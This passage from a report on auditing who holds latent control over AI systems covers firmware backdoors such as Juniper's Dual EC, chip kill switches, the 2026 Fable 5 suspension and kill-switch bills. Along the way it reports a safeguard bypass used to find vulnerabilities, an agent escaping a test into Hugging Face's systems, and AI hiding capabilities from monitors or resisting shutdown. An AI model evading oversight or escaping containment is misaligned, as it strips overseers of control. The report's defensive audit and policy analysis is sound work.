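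AMI had a fix ready when Eclypsium published the flaw, but each server maker had to add it to its own firmware, and each owner then had to take servers out of use for a while to install it. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, the first management controller flaw on that list. CISA did not say who was exploiting it or against whom.

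Until the flaw was fixed on a server, everyone who could send messages to its controller had latent control. An inventory based on passwords would have missed all of them. Owners could reduce how many people had this access before a fix was available by putting the controllers on a separate network, so an auditor needs a map of that network as well as the firmware's version number.

Secure Boot depends on a platform key, which controls the list of signatures that a machine accepts. AMI gave server and computer makers sample keys for testing, with names that included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and expected the makers to replace them, but many never did. The security company Binarly disclosed this flaw, known as PKfail, in July 2024. It had found sample keys in more than a tenth of the firmware files it had collected, on hundreds of models from companies including Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro,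 some released as early as 2012. Somebody had posted the secret half of one of these keys on GitHub in December 2022, in a file with a four-character password.

Anyone with that key and administrator access to an affected machine could make it accept a hostile program that starts before the operating system and can survive a reinstall of that system. The server's maker held the platform key, but so did AMI, other makers with the same sample key and anyone who had found the file. A control inventory would probably have listed only the server's maker. An auditor should ask who generated a key and who has ever had a copy. Comparing the keys on a company's servers with the published list of test keys takes a few minutes.

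Someone who found a way to forge signatures that servers accept would gain the signer's power without stealing the signing key. Firmware is slow to adapt to such a discovery because some chips have the key for checking signatures permanently built in. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, mentions a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and large technology companies in early December 2026 that advances in AI had put current encryption at risk.

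### How a backdoor at Juniper changed hands

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and governments used these firewalls to encrypt the connections between their offices. The most important change replaced a single number and exploited a weakness that Juniper itself had added years earlier.

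That weakness was Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had designed and the US standards agency had approved in 2006. Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. Dual EC uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve on which adding two points gives a third. It also keeps a secret number $s$. In each round it computes

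$$\text{output} = x(sQ), \qquad \text{next } s = x(sP)$$

where $sQ$ means $Q$ added to itself $s$ times, and $x$ takes the first coordinate of the resulting point. Working backwards from $sQ$ to $s$ is infeasible, so the output normally reveals nothing useful. But suppose someone picked the points so that $P = dQ$ and kept the number $d$. They can recover the point $sQ$ from the output and multiply it by $d$:

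$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

This gives them the next $s$, from which they can compute every number the generator produces from then on. The standard drops 16 bits from each output, so the eavesdropper has to try only about 65,000 possibilities. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, described this possible attack in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone knew $d$ for the official points, and nobody could have found out by testing the generator.

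Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS in 2008 with its own $Q$. When documents leaked by Edward Snowden revived suspicions about Dual EC in 2013, Juniper replied that its firewalls were safe because they passed the output through a second generator. But a programming error made the firewalls skip this step and send out unprotected Dual EC output.

By then an intruder with access to Juniper's source code had already exploited the weakness, replacing Juniper's $Q$ with another in 2012. Juniper built, signed and shipped the altered versions for about three years without noticing. A later unauthorised change added a fixed password that let anyone who knew it log in to a firewall as an administrator. In 2016 Stephen Checkoway and colleagues put a $Q$ of their own into the firmware and showed that they could then decrypt a firewall's connections just by listening. Listening alone does not change how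 a system behaves, but it can reveal administrators' passwords sent over such connections.

Researchers have established that the intruder changed $Q$ and that whoever chose the new $Q$ could have known the matching $d$, but not that anyone knew $d$ for Juniper's original $Q$. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon, a customer, insisted on it, and that Juniper's investigators had linked the 2012 change to a hacking group working for the Chinese government. No government has publicly confirmed either claim.

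If Bloomberg's account is right, a backdoor that suited one government later served a rival. The new $Q$ would also have locked out anyone who held the old $d$, so the power changed hands without either holder having to announce it. An inventory that recorded only who held the secret number would have been out of date in 2012. A more useful inventory would have recorded that the firewall's $Q$ could be replaced, and listed everyone who could replace it by editing the source code.

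### Hidden locks in Polish trains

In 2022, Impuls trains belonging to a regional railway in Lower Silesia, Poland, would not move after a workshop called SPS had serviced them. SPS had won the maintenance contract against competitors including Newag, which had built the trains. The mechanics had followed the manual and could find no fault. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who copied the program from the trains' control computers and worked out what it did without the source code.

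The researchers reported several conditions that would disable a train. One version of the program locked a train that had stood still for about ten days, as it might during a major repair. Another contained the map coordinates of workshops, including those of Newag's competitors, and locked trains that spent time there. Some versions reacted to the replacement of a part, and one train was programmed to report a faulty compressor from a certain date. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of cab controls that released a lock. They examined about 30 trains from several railways and found similar features in most of them.

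Newag denied installing the locks, suggested that someone else might have tampered with the software, and sued both the researchers and SPS. Trains that had been stuck ran again once the researchers removed the lock, which is strong evidence that the locks existed. The evidence about who wrote them is less direct. Newag would have benefited if customers had concluded that only it could repair its trains, but that doesn't prove it wrote the locks.

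No ordinary test would have found these locks, because a train ran normally until it had spent ten days in a targeted workshop. The researchers found the conditions by reading the firmware. They also compared trains of the same type and used differences between supposedly identical programs to decide where to look. An auditor of AI servers could make a similar comparison with little effort, by checking firmware hashes across a fleet and asking the maker to explain any differences.

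Three specialists took months to read the firmware of even a train's control computer. Nvidia publishes the source code for part of its Linux driver, but not for its GPU firmware. Hidden code that stops a chip on a certain date or in a certain location would be among the easier things to find in that firmware, because the program has to check the date or location somewhere.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

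On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed to comply with US export rules. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* recounts that the US had just allowed Nvidia to sell the chip to China again. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips, and claims that the technology to locate them and shut them down remotely was ready. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such technology.

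David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, answered a few days later in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that they run in places such as medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a remote shutdown could be dangerous. His main argument was that a hostile party may find a secret way in that was built for a trusted one. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s and whose built-in access for officials turned out to have serious flaws. Juniper's firewalls are arguably a better example, because someone actually took over the mechanism there.

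This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it is not evidence that Nvidia hasn't built one. Nvidia would lose a great deal if anyone caught it lying, which makes its denial somewhat more credible. Outsiders could check the denial only by examining the firmware and the chip's design, and nobody has published such an examination of the H20. So both the Chinese regulator's suspicion and Nvidia's denial remain unproved.

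Smuggling offers slight, indirect evidence that Nvidia cannot find and disable all of its chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China. According to McGuire, Huang could not or would not say how many chips had gone there. A company able to find and disable every chip might have been expected to track the smuggled ones or shut them off, although a company with a secret switch would also have a strong reason never to use it.

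Even if the denial is true, Nvidia has latent control over many AI systems, because it signs the drivers and firmware that its customers install. It could release a driver that won't run in certain places or on certain chips. Unlike a kill switch, such a driver would affect only customers who installed it. Nvidia's power over a particular system therefore depends on whether the owner installs updates automatically.

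### Laws and tools for locating chips

American lawmakers have concentrated on finding out where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some mechanism for detecting diversion. The strictest option is for the chip to answer signals from computers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply takes time $t$, the chip's distance from the computer is at most

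$$d_{\max} = \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

where $v$ is the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres per second. A reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further off, but can't make it arrive sooner. Someone could still send a false reply from another machine in the right place, so each chip also needs a secret key that identifies it.

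In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

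In late 2025 Nvidia launched software that reports the location of GPUs in data centres. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, reports Nvidia's assurance that the software contains no kill switch. The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs will have to use the tool. The Commerce Department can use the records in its audits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to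 tell Singapore from Shanghai but not to identify a building.

Reporting a chip's location does not give Nvidia control over the models running on it. But a company that wants to disable only some chips has to know which ones they are, and location data makes that easier. The reporting software also has to run on the customer's servers and send messages out, so an auditor should find out what it can change there and who publishes its updates.

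People have disputed whether the bill would bring kill switches closer since it appeared. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* in August 2025 said that the bill left them possible. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, counters that the text "explicitly forbids" them. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip work only in approved places. On that wording, the Act would not stop Nvidia from building a kill switch.

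The bill has also become more flexible. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required a chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location before it could leave the country. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 also allowed physical measures such as periodic inspections, and it gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an importer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand.

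As of early December 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, and that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. McGuire expects Congress to pass it by the end of the year. The version Faisal describes would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

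Inspectors who count chips in a warehouse gain no power over the models that run on them. But a tracking mechanism in the firmware would add code that customers can't easily read or remove, with its own keys and updates. An auditor would have to include whoever controls those keys and updates in the inventory of latent control.

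## Who can order these companies to use their power?

Whoever holds the keys to a device's software may have to use them on someone else's orders. In February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of the iPhone's operating system for the FBI. Investigators wanted to open a phone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, but too many wrong passcodes might have erased its data. The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone accepts only software signed by Apple. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case in March after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

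An audit of technical access would have listed Apple as the holder of the signing key and left out the judge. It could just as easily miss owners and contract partners. A parent company can replace the directors of a subsidiary that refuses its requests. A cloud company that rents machines to a host can threaten to take them back, if the contract allows it. Derived control is less certain than having a password, because the company that receives the order may resist, as Apple did, or be unable to comply.

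Some orders are also secret. In February 2025 newspapers reported that the British government had ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups. British law forbids a company to reveal such an order. Later that month Apple stopped offering that form of encryption to new users in Britain, without confirming that it had received an order. An auditor who asks a company which orders it has received may therefore get an incomplete answer, so it is safer to list the orders that each government could lawfully give.

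### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

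The directive covered foreigners inside the country because, under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that this can apply even if a company's foreign employees reach the model only through an internal tool. The firm calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available).

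CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order had a much wider effect than its wording suggested because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply. Someone who read only the legal text might have concluded that it would not affect American customers. An auditor who wants to know what a government could do to a system should therefore find out what the host can switch off separately, such as a single account, country or model.

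The government has not fully explained its reasons. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic later identified the cause as a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

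That is one party's account of a dispute, although other researchers could check the claim about weaker models if they had the report. The government said little publicly. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. When it ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quoted his post. Amazon's researchers supplied the information, but the government was free to ignore it, so their involvement doesn't show that Amazon had latent control over the model.

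On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives the figure as 19. Fable 5 customers were without the model for about 19 days.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. The filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, in *The Batch*, adds that some users complained of refusals to answer basic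 biology questions. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster reports of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Someone who can decide both when a system is shut down and when it is restored can bargain over how it will behave. In June, an order to stop led to a change in the answers that programmers around the world received. No public evidence shows that officials dictated the filter's design, and Anthropic had its own reasons to fix a bypass. But an auditor who records a government's power over a host as "shutdown only" is probably understating that power.

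A request can have a similar effect. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls that limited preview government-mandated. The request amounted to derived control only if OpenAI could not have refused safely, which is hard to say given what had happened to Anthropic.

### Proposals for a kill switch

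In June, Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. Several politicians have since proposed laws or rules on shutting down AI systems, usually under the name "kill switch".

| | June 2026 directive | House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act | California's executive order |
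|---|---|---|---|
| Who could trigger a shutdown | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Undecided |
| Against what | Foreigners' access to two named models | Large commercial systems, after a listed type of incident | Frontier models, not yet defined |
| Review | No published procedure | Reconsideration by the same department, then a federal appeals court | Undecided |
| Status in early December 2026 | Lifted on 30 June | In committee | Experts are advising on recommendations |

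The order that Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued on 18 September gives no one new power to stop a model. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order does not yet require a shutoff, but that Newsom has asked experts to consider one. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers and mentions another proposal under consideration, to place independent inspectors inside AI companies. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order revives parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled.

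The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is much more specific. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would cover companies that offer others a system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. They would have to keep the ability to stop the model, cut off all its users, or suspend a particular account or pattern of use.

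The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage;
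- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- control was lost, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

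The bill probably would not have covered the June bypass, which caused no known deaths or damage and in which the model was doing what a user had asked. It also may not cover the July breach that prompted it, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that once the agent got out, the test was no longer the "controlled environment" that the bill requires for this exclusion.

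Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. The Senate also has a bill, S. 5417, and Thomas Kean has made another proposal in the House.

### A switch may belong to someone else

The House bill directs its orders at the company that offers the system, but that company is not always able to stop it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes shutdown mechanisms at many levels, from power and chips to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. For example, someone could block one internet address or many at the network level, or disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre at the level of physical infrastructure.

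The intervention that will work depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the host can close the account. If an agent has escaped to other people's machines without the host's knowledge, someone first has to find out where it is running, and several intervention owners may then have to act together to stop it. The House bill treats a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. But if the system copied those weights to a server in another country, the copy would keep running even if the company fully obeyed the Secretary's order.

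Any intervention owner may belong on an auditor's list of holders. A data centre's landlord can usually stop a model, even if it doesn't know which models run there, and so can the companies that supply the building's power and network connection. A court can give orders to any of these companies, as well as to the host. The landlord and suppliers can only stop the system or slow it down, so most of them matter more to a hospital that can't work without its AI than to one that is worried about slanted answers.

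### Whether anyone should have this power

Supporters of a kill switch argue that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous system, and that the developer might hesitate. A developer that shuts down a popular model loses money and is embarrassed, while other people may suffer most of the harm if the model stays on. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), adds that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

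A simple calculation shows why such a power might be worth having even if officials often used it needlessly. Suppose a shutdown costs $C$, and with probability $p$ it prevents a disaster that would cost $H$. It is worthwhile on average if

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If the shutdown costs $50 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, the threshold for acting is a 0.5% chance of disaster. An official who acted at that threshold would be right to do so, even though no disaster would have occurred in 199 out of 200 such cases.

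But the same calculation also supports the opposing case, because a sensible official who followed it would order many shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary. A dishonest official could use it as an excuse, since a very small probability is hard to disprove. Shutdowns can also do great harm. A hospital or a power company may have built its work around the model, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of how businesses would keep going. A government might also use the power against a company it has quarrelled with. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic before June, though no public evidence connects that dispute to the export directive. A thief who gains control of a switch can use it too, which was part of Nvidia's argument against building one into its chips.

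Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals leave it unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The text of the House bill does answer these questions, but it is unclear how far its answers would protect a company or its customers.

Court review under the bill would come late. The company might wait a week for the Secretary's reply, and a court could easily take longer than the 18 days the June controls lasted. Still, having to explain an order to judges should discourage a frivolous one. The bill also offers more review than Anthropic could count on in June. The main export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions under it from the law that courts normally apply to federal agencies, so if the directive relied on that statute, Anthropic would have needed narrower grounds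 for a challenge, such as the Constitution. But the bill would not repeal those older powers, and an official who found its conditions inconvenient could go back to export controls. The bill also sets no expiry date for a shutdown order. A limit of a few days, unless a judge agreed to extend it, would do more to prevent abuse than a court case after the fact, and would hardly slow the response to a real emergency.

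Records would help expose abuse only if someone independent sees them. Under the bill, a company would preserve the weights and activity data and tell users about the order as far as practicable. The Secretary would report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might learn that a shutdown happened without being able to judge whether it was necessary.

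Keeping the scope narrow would be difficult. The threshold of ten deaths is clear, but "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe a lot of ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents. The Secretary would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the official who gives the orders would influence who can receive them.

The requirement that companies be able to suspend individual accounts or patterns of use would probably have helped in June, by giving the government a narrower restriction to ask for. But narrow restrictions are also easier to misuse without anyone noticing. Hundreds of millions of people can notice when a model disappears, but if one newspaper's account stops working, or the model loses one ability for one group of users, it may look like a technical fault. An auditor should therefore give the power to impose narrow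 restrictions a lower score for collateral damage and a higher score for the chance that its use goes unnoticed.

These safeguards, including reports to Congress, would not stop an intruder. But the bill would leave the switch with the company, so someone who broke into the Department of Homeland Security's computers could send a false order but could not turn anything off, as long as someone at the company called back to check. Requiring a second person would also catch some honest mistakes. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the whole state a warning of an incoming missile. The correction took 38 minutes, partly because nobody had prepared one, and the agency afterwards required two people to send an alert. A host could prepare for a mistaken shutdown by practising how to bring the model back.

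### How Europe scores exposure to foreign orders

For a customer in Europe, the June directive was a foreign government's decision to cut off nearly everyone in their country. The European Commission had already begun to measure this kind of exposure. In October 2025 it published the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, a method for comparing the cloud services that EU institutions buy.

The framework has eight objectives. One concerns the law, and asks which country's law governs the provider, whether foreign laws that apply across borders could reach it, and through what channels a government outside the EU could compel access to data or systems. Another objective covers ownership and includes whether the service could continue if someone demanded its suspension. Others deal with matters such as the supply chain, daily operations, and data and AI. The buyer puts a provider on a scale for each objective,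 from 0, where parties outside the EU have exclusive control, to 4, where control is entirely European and only EU law applies. A provider that falls below the buyer's minimum on any objective is out. The buyer then ranks the rest by an overall score:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i\,\frac{s_i}{m_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of points the provider earned on objective $i$, $m_i$ is the maximum, and $w_i$ is the weight. The supply chain counts for 20% of the score and legal exposure for only 10%, so a provider with no points for legal exposure and full marks elsewhere would score 90%. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether a foreign government can order a shutdown, and a buyer who cares about that has to set a high minimum for the legal objective.

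The framework rightly covers more than the location of the servers. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement, although he said it had not happened. American law can reach the American parent of a French subsidiary even when the subsidiary's machines are in France.

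But the framework measures how European a service is, not how few people can change it. A provider can earn full marks even if its own government could order it to alter a model's answers, or if one employee could alter them alone. The overall score also doesn't show how quickly a foreign order would take effect or whether customers would learn of it. An auditor could use the legal objective as a list of questions for each provider, and ask the same questions about governments inside the EU.

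## How can an auditor list everyone who could change the system?

An auditor can start with an answer a user receives and work backwards. The control inventory should include everyone who can edit the software or text that shaped the answer, and everyone who can give those editors orders or take over their accounts. The auditor will need help from several organisations because, as Neumann and Singh observed, each mostly sees only the parts it manages.

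### The procedure

1. Fix the served configuration. The auditor chooses a date and writes down what was running then, including the hash of the weights, the full system prompt, the versions of the filters, the settings, the software and the machines. If a host won't disclose an item, the auditor records a gap and assumes that the host can change it.
2. List the parts that somebody could change separately. If an agent chooses its own tools while it runs, the catalogue it chooses from counts as a part.
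3. Find out who can write to each part. The best evidence is the permission list in the system that stores the part, since a written policy may describe a review that staff know how to avoid, as happened at xAI. Many of the writers will be programs, such as build servers.
4. Add whoever controls the writers, such as an administrator who can reset their passwords, a parent company, or a government that can give them orders. Then add whoever controls those parties, and continue until a round turns up nobody new above the audit's cutoff for remote possibilities.
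5. Record the six attributes of each holder's power, from reach to the number of people needed, together with the means of control and the evidence for it.
6. Test a sample of the entries, and search separately for holders who are missing.

The first step takes some care because a model's name doesn't identify a configuration. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a model. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged system prompt. No refusal on the other route did. A customer can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer of the service supplied it. An inventory that recorded only the model's name would treat the two routes as one system and might miss whoever runs the hidden layer, if there is one.

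The third and fourth steps resemble a method that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI recommends for protecting an organisation's most important computers. ANSSI's *Back to basics trusted core* starts with the few machines that management of the whole network depends on, and identifies two kinds of path to them. A control path exists where one resource legitimately manages another, and an attack path exists where someone who broke into the first resource could probably take over the second because of a weakness in how it is set up. The French edition, *Essentiel coeur de confiance*, recommends repeating the analysis whenever the core's boundary changes, because a newly added machine has its own controllers.

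An auditor should distinguish control paths from attack paths. An engineer with permission to edit the system prompt has a control path, which lasts until somebody withdraws the permission. An outsider who could exploit an old flaw in the prompt editor has an attack path, which the next update may remove.

### Drawing control as a graph

John Lambert, a security engineer at Microsoft, wrote in 2015 that "defenders think in lists" while "attackers think in graphs". A graph in this sense is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows. Lambert complained that companies kept lists of their important machines while intruders looked for chains of permissions leading to those machines.

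The best-developed tools for finding such chains work on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the users and computers on an organisation's network. Its domain administrators can control nearly everything on the network. In a 2014 talk, *Chemins de contrôle en environnement Active Directory*, Lucas Bouillot and Emmanuel Gras of ANSSI said that who administers a domain is a simple question with a complex answer. Anyone can read the list of members of the Domain Admins group, but a technician who can reset a member's password can act as that member, and so can anyone who controls the technician's computer. The accompanying paper, *Chemins de controle Active Directory*, builds each chain from links where one user or machine directly controls another. It finds these links using permissions and other facts, such as which machines a person logs in to.

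BloodHound, an open-source program, automatically searches for chains of permissions. *BloodHound and Attack Path Analysis* gives an example in which an ordinary user belongs to a group, the group has full control over a second user's account, and the second user belongs to another group that can back up servers. Each of these permissions might pass a review on its own, but the combination is dangerous. Each permission runs in only one direction, as hackndo explains in an introduction to the program, so a path from the user to the administrators doesn't imply a path back.

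The same method works for an AI system. The nodes are the parties and the parts, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first can change the second. The last node is the model's output. A holder is any party with a path to it:

$$H = \{\,h : h \to v_1 \to v_2 \to \dots \to \text{output}\,\}$$

$H$ is the set of holders, $h$ is a party, and $v_1$, $v_2$ and so on are the parties and parts on the path from $h$ to the output. A party has direct control if the only thing between it and the output is the part it can edit, and derived control if its path includes at least one other party or account. To find everyone in $H$, a program starts at the output, follows every arrow backwards and marks each node it reaches. It checks each arrow only once, so it can search a graph with a million arrows in seconds.

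In practice the search takes a single command, such as the one-line database query in *AD Miner* (Vannier, Besnard and Boisset, 2024) that returns every control path to the domain administrators. Collecting the arrows is harder. Programs can now gather many of them. Techzine's *BloodHound sniffs out attack paths in Okta GitHub and Mac environments* reports that the paid version of BloodHound covers Okta, which manages logins for many companies, and GitHub, where many companies store code and prompts. No program will find other arrows, such as those from a shareholder to a host or from a former employee to a trigger phrase, so an auditor still has to draw them by hand after reading contracts, ownership records and laws.

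Some of the six attributes can be calculated from the steps along a path. If a path has $k$ steps, step $i$ takes time $t_i$, and the chance that nobody notices it is $q_i$, then

$$t = t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_k, \qquad q = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k$$

The second formula assumes that the chance of noticing one step doesn't depend on whether another was noticed. Suppose a password reset takes five minutes and has a 50% chance of going unnoticed, while an edit to the prompt takes two minutes and has an 80% chance. The whole path takes seven minutes and has a 40% chance of going unnoticed. A holder's quickest path may not be the one most likely to go unnoticed, so some holders need more than one entry.

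### A hospital assistant with eight holders

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI assistant answers nurses' questions. Six staff members can each edit its system prompt alone. Two identity administrators, who manage the hospital's logins, can't edit the prompt from their own accounts, but either can reset any editor's password and log in as that editor. Eight people can therefore change the assistant's answers alone, but only six of them are on the prompt's permission list.

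The hospital now requires two different editors to approve every change. Ordinary arrows can't show this, because an editor has a path only when acting with another editor, so the auditor needs a slightly different search. It starts from the accounts that a person or group already has, adds every account or part whose conditions they can meet, and repeats until there is nothing left to add.

The search stops immediately for a single editor, because one account is not enough to change the prompt. An administrator also starts with one account but can gain access to all six editors' accounts by resetting their passwords, and two of those accounts are enough to approve a change. The number of people who can act alone therefore falls from eight to two.

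| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Editors who can act alone | 6 | 0 |
| Administrators who can act alone | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs of editors who can act only together | 0 | 15 |
| Entries in the inventory | 8 | 17 |

The number of entries more than doubles, although the assistant has become safer, because six people can form 15 pairs and each pair is now a joint holder. A hospital that judged its progress by the length of the inventory would wrongly conclude that the assistant had become less safe, so the auditor should sort the entries by the number of people needed to make a change.

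The hospital could remove the last two lone holders by requiring a second administrator to approve every password reset. Changing the prompt would then require two editors or both administrators. However, an editor who forgets a password at night may have to wait until both administrators are awake. Many organisations keep an emergency account for such cases, and anyone who can open the envelope containing its password is also a holder.

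The count also depends on facts that the story leaves out. If one software manager can switch off the two-editor rule, that manager is a third lone holder. If the administrators can create new editor accounts, they are harder to catch than if they had to reset two editors' passwords, because editors who suddenly can't log in would probably complain. The inventory so far covers only the prompt. The model's host and the people who write the treatment guidelines the assistant reads can change its answers without editing the prompt.

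Password resets are a weakness. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, the cleaning products company Clorox alleged that the help desk run by its contractor Cognizant had reset passwords for a caller in August 2023 without checking the caller's identity. The caller was a hacker, and Clorox put the damage from the resulting attack at about $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility and said that Clorox had hired it only for limited help desk work. If Clorox's account is right, anyone who called the help desk with a convincing story could have gained access to its network. A hospital that outsources its help desk should include the contractor's staff in the graph.

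### A question with no general answer

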